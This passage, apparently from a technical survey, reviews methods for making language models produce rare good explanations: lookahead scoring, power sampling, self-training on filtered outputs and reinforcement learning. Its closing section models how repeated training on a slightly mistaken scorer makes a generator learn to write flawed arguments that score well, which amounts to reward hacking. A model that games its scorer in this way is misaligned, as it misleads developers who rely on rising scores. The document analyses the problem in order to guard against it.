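A filter judges an explanation only after it is complete, but scoring the text along the way could save a lot of work. Suppose D is rare because it needs four unusual steps, each of which the generator takes one time in ten. Generating a complete D then takes 10,000 draws on average. If a scorer could recognise each correct step as soon as it appeared, the generator could retry that step until it succeeded, which would take about ten tries per step, or 40 in all.

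The scorer has to evaluate unfinished arguments, so it may reject a useful first step that looks irrelevant until the third step uses it. Rejecting that step removes every explanation that would have followed from it.

*Drift* (Li, Yan and He, 2025) applies scores in this way to explanations. A trained classifier first chooses the answer, for example the number of points a student's biology response deserves. A general language model then extends several candidate explanations in parallel. After each token, an expert model trained on similar material gives every candidate a "lookahead reward", which measures how well the new text fits both the preceding text and the text the expert model predicts will follow. The candidate with the highest average score becomes the explanation.

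The tests used 100 questions from each of seven sets. With a Llama model of 8 billion parameters, average accuracy rose from 42% to 74%, largely because the classifier was more accurate than the language model. The faithfulness score rose from 0.050 to 0.112, the same average as when the expert wrote the explanations alone. A simpler method that mixed the two models' token probabilities did much worse on the biology answers and produced no usable response more than half the time.

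The faithfulness score measures whether an explanation responds to changes in the question. In some tests, the researchers inserted a word into the question and checked whether it appeared in the new explanation. An explanation that copied the question would do well on these tests, and the new method's explanations did share far more wording with the prompt than the original model's. These explanations also can't be faithful in the sense used here, because the classifier produced the answer and the language model that explains it has no access to the classifier's reasons.

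The expert's scores can only rank continuations that the language model proposes, so they can't help if the model never proposes a good one. Fixing the answer in advance might help, because it can make the model explain an answer it would not have given.

### Resampling towards likely text

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) also revises text during generation, but uses the model's own probability as the score. Its target, called the power distribution, gives each complete text a probability proportional to P(e | q)^α, with α = 4 in most experiments.

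The power distribution raises the probability of each whole explanation to a power α, whereas sampling at a low temperature sharpens the distribution one token at a time. Suppose one opening word leads to a single explanation with probability 0.4, and another leads to three explanations with probability 0.2 each. With α = 2, the power distribution gives the first word a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and the second 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so the first is more likely. Sampling at temperature 0.5 squares the probabilities of the words themselves, which gives weights of 0.4² = 0.16 and 0.6² = 0.36, so the second is more likely.

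Nobody can compute the power distribution directly, because that would mean adding up over every possible text. Karan and Du approximate it by repeated revision. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The software then picks a random position in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything from there on, and replaces the old version e with the new version e′ with probability

min{1, [P(e′ | q)^α × Q(e | e′)] / [P(e | q)^α × Q(e′ | e)]}.

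Here Q(e′ | e) is the probability of proposing e′ when the current text is e. After ten such revisions, the model writes the next block. On MATH500, this method generated nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

Power sampling raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500 from 49.6% to 74.8%, without training or an outside scorer. A version of the model trained by reinforcement learning reached 78.5%, but power sampling beat it on programming problems. Low temperature alone reached 69.0% on MATH500, so most of the gain there didn't need the revisions. With many draws per problem, power sampling solved no more problems than the base model, so it made right answers more frequent only on problems the base model could already solve.

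When good explanations are improbable, the method makes them even less likely to be generated. If each kind of explanation in the example had only one wording, α = 4 would raise A's share from 60% to 94%, cut C's from 10% to 0.07% and make D impossible in practice.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu et al., 2026) tested power sampling on harder problems. Power sampling raised MATH-500 scores by two to four percentage points for three base models, but it did not consistently raise AIME scores. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the share of AIME responses without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%, and the share that ended in repetition doubled to 13%.

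Later work has made power sampling more efficient. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a follow-up with the same main title as Karan and Du's paper, restarts the text at points where the next token was uncertain, since those are likely to be real decisions. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) also concentrates on uncertain points. It cites another method that multiplies the power distribution by an outside reward. If the reward were a plausibility score, this would be close to Becker and Soatto's target, but the paper notes that the method works only where a reliable outside check exists.

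### Training on what a scorer accepts

A developer can train the generator on explanations that pass the filter, instead of filtering every time. The extra sampling then happens once, during training.

*ZARA* did this with small models of 0.2 to 2.7 billion parameters. A model first learns from 48 worked examples and then writes answers and explanations for new questions. Three existing models, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, score the explanations. The first model then trains again with the high-scoring explanations added to its training data. No one supplies the right answers to the new questions.

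The scoring is closer to real entailment than Becker and Soatto's prompt is. One task asks which of two sentences makes no sense. If the model picks "i drove my computer to the gas station" and explains that you can't drive a computer, the scoring tests whether the explanation contradicts the sentence. Each type of task needs its own way of turning an answer and explanation into such a test.

The largest model's accuracy rose by 2 to 5 percentage points on all four tasks. The smallest model's accuracy fell from 41.4% to 39.5% on commonsense questions with five options, perhaps because training on the new data overwrote some of what it had learned. A separate score for how closely each explanation's wording matches one written by a person rose by similar amounts. This is weak evidence that the explanations improved. The score rose almost exactly in proportion to accuracy, so the model may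 have given more correct answers without explaining them any better.

A newer method corrects for how common a wording is. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, start from the fact that a model may judge a response to be correct and yet hardly ever write it. Their corrected score is

log P(e | q) − log P′(e | q),

where P′ is the probability of the same text when the prompt asks for an incorrect response. A common wording is likely under both prompts, so its popularity largely cancels out. A cheaper version uses the text's probability without any question in place of P′. On a test of following instructions, the cheaper correction raised the AUROC for telling good responses from bad from 0.575 to 0.810, before any training.

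The training takes two responses to the same question and uses a yes-or-no prompt to get the model's estimate of how likely each is to be correct. It then adjusts the model so that the response judged more likely to be correct also gets the higher corrected score. For a Gemma model with 31 billion parameters, this raised AUROC on programming problems from 0.729 to 0.942, compared with 0.869 for the best competing method.

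These tests rank fixed responses, many of them written by other models, and none of the responses explains an answer. A response's corrected score can also rise because P′ falls, even if the model is no more likely to generate the response. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown an effect on the answers the model gives when it always picks the most probable token.

The source of the training text determines whether these methods can correct a model's blind spots. *ZARA* learns only from its own model's output, so on a given question it can't reward a kind of explanation that never appears there. Training on responses from other sources can raise the probability of text that the model would almost never produce otherwise.

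### Does reinforcement learning add new reasoning?

Reinforcement learning is the most widely used way to train models to reason. For mathematics and programming, the reward usually depends only on whether the final answer is right or the program passes its tests. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches the model new reasoning or only increases how often it uses reasoning the base model could already produce. If it only does the second, it can't lead the model to explanations that the base model never generates.

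Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning mostly changes how often models produce reasoning they were already capable of. They compared base models with trained versions on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained versions solved more problems with one or a few tries at each, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics set, a 32B base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version in 128 tries. The trained models' reasoning was also fairly probable under the base models, which suggests that the base models could already generate it.

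They checked some of the reasoning by hand, so part of their evidence concerns explanations. On GSM8K, they looked at problems that a model answered correctly in fewer than 5% of its tries. The base model had solved 25 such problems, and for 24 of them at least one correct answer came with correct reasoning. The trained model had also solved 25, and 23 of those had at least one correct answer with correct reasoning. On AIME, the base model produced valid reasoning for five of six such problems, and the trained model did so for four of six.

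In Wen and colleagues' study, the trained version stayed ahead of the base model when a judge model also had to approve the reasoning. But that judge misses many errors, and Yue and colleagues checked few problems by hand, so neither study settles whether reinforcement learning can go beyond the base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that it can if the training follows a curriculum, a planned sequence of problems.

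Zhang and colleagues looked for the places where training changes a model's text. They had Qwen3-4B-Base write solutions to 120 AIME problems, but used a trained version's most probable next token wherever it differed from the base model's. The trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens this way. Single attempts were correct 10.0% of the time for the base model, 19.3% for the trained model and 18.4% for the combination, so changing those few tokens recovered about 90% of the gain from training.

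The word "Alright" was surprisingly important. The trained model's solutions usually begin with it, and forcing the base model to do the same raised its accuracy to 13.2%. The other borrowed words added about five percentage points. Inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules didn't have the same effect.

These results are consistent with both sides of the dispute. The base model writes nearly all of the text, so it can clearly carry out most of the reasoning. But the combined solutions averaged about 6,200 tokens, about 250 of them borrowed. If the base model gave each of those 250 a probability of 0.2 (an invented figure), it would produce them all unaided about once in 10¹⁷⁴ attempts. The argument itself is much more probable, because other wordings could express it. Still, an argument can consist entirely of steps the model can carry out and be too improbable to sample in practice.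 Much of the disagreement is about whether such an argument counts as already being in the model.

Training also reduces variety, and Zhang and colleagues found that some of this loss is avoidable. With 256 tries per problem, their combination of two models solved 67.5% of the problems, while the trained model solved 61.4%. The combination has to run both models for every token, so it is more useful as an experiment than as a way to generate explanations.

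On balance, the evidence from these small and medium-sized models suggests that reinforcement learning mainly makes existing reasoning more frequent. This is still useful, because when a kind of explanation goes from one in 10,000 draws to one in ten, everyone who uses the model can get it. Training on other questions can also help a model with a question it couldn't explain well before. For example, Labiad and colleagues' concept generator helped on problems it had never trained on.

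Yue and colleagues found that distillation, which trains a model on text written by a stronger one, adds reasoning more directly. Distilled models solved problems that their base models could not solve even with many tries. Distillation requires a stronger model that can already write the explanation.

### When training builds in the scorer's errors

Training applies a score repeatedly, so it has a much larger effect than reweighting once. Suppose each round of training multiplies the probability of every kind of explanation by its score and then rescales. Suppose also that the kinds include E from the earlier example, a fluent argument with a hidden error that the generator writes once in a thousand draws. The scorer gives E 0.99, slightly more than the 0.98 it gives D, the complete argument.

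| Rounds | A and B | C | D | E | D if the scorer recognises E as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 5% | 93% | 0.2% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 50 | 0% | 45% | 3% | 52% | 7% |
| 100 | 0% | 1% | 3% | 96% | 83% |

When the scorer gives E a low score, the rarest kind of explanation becomes the usual one after a hundred rounds. If the scores contain a single mistake, the generator instead ends up writing the flawed argument almost every time. The two cases look nearly the same for the first ten rounds, and the average score rises throughout in both.

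The calculation assumes that every kind appears in the training sample in exact proportion to its probability. But with eight samples per question, D would at first appear for only about one question in 1,250, and E for about one in 125, so the flawed argument has about ten times as many chances to be rewarded early on.

Training can reinforce any habit of the scorer instead of E. A generator trained on ratings that favour good grammar over accuracy will learn to write smoothly. If the generator is also the scorer, training reinforces the mistakes it can't detect. Rodriguez and colleagues guard against this where they have labels, by dropping any labelled pair that would make a correct response less likely or an incorrect one more likely. For unlabelled pairs, they rely on the model's own judgment. Rewarding only correct final answers avoids some of these errors, but it still reinforces bad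 arguments that happen to reach the correct answer.

A developer can replace a faulty filter without changing the generator. But training the generator on the filter's scores builds the fault into the generator, which will repeat it on new questions and may have stopped writing the better explanations that a new scorer would choose. The old score is also no longer a fair test, because the generator has learned to do well on it. To check whether the explanations improved, developers need a measure that wasn't used in training, such as expert ratings or predictions about new cases.
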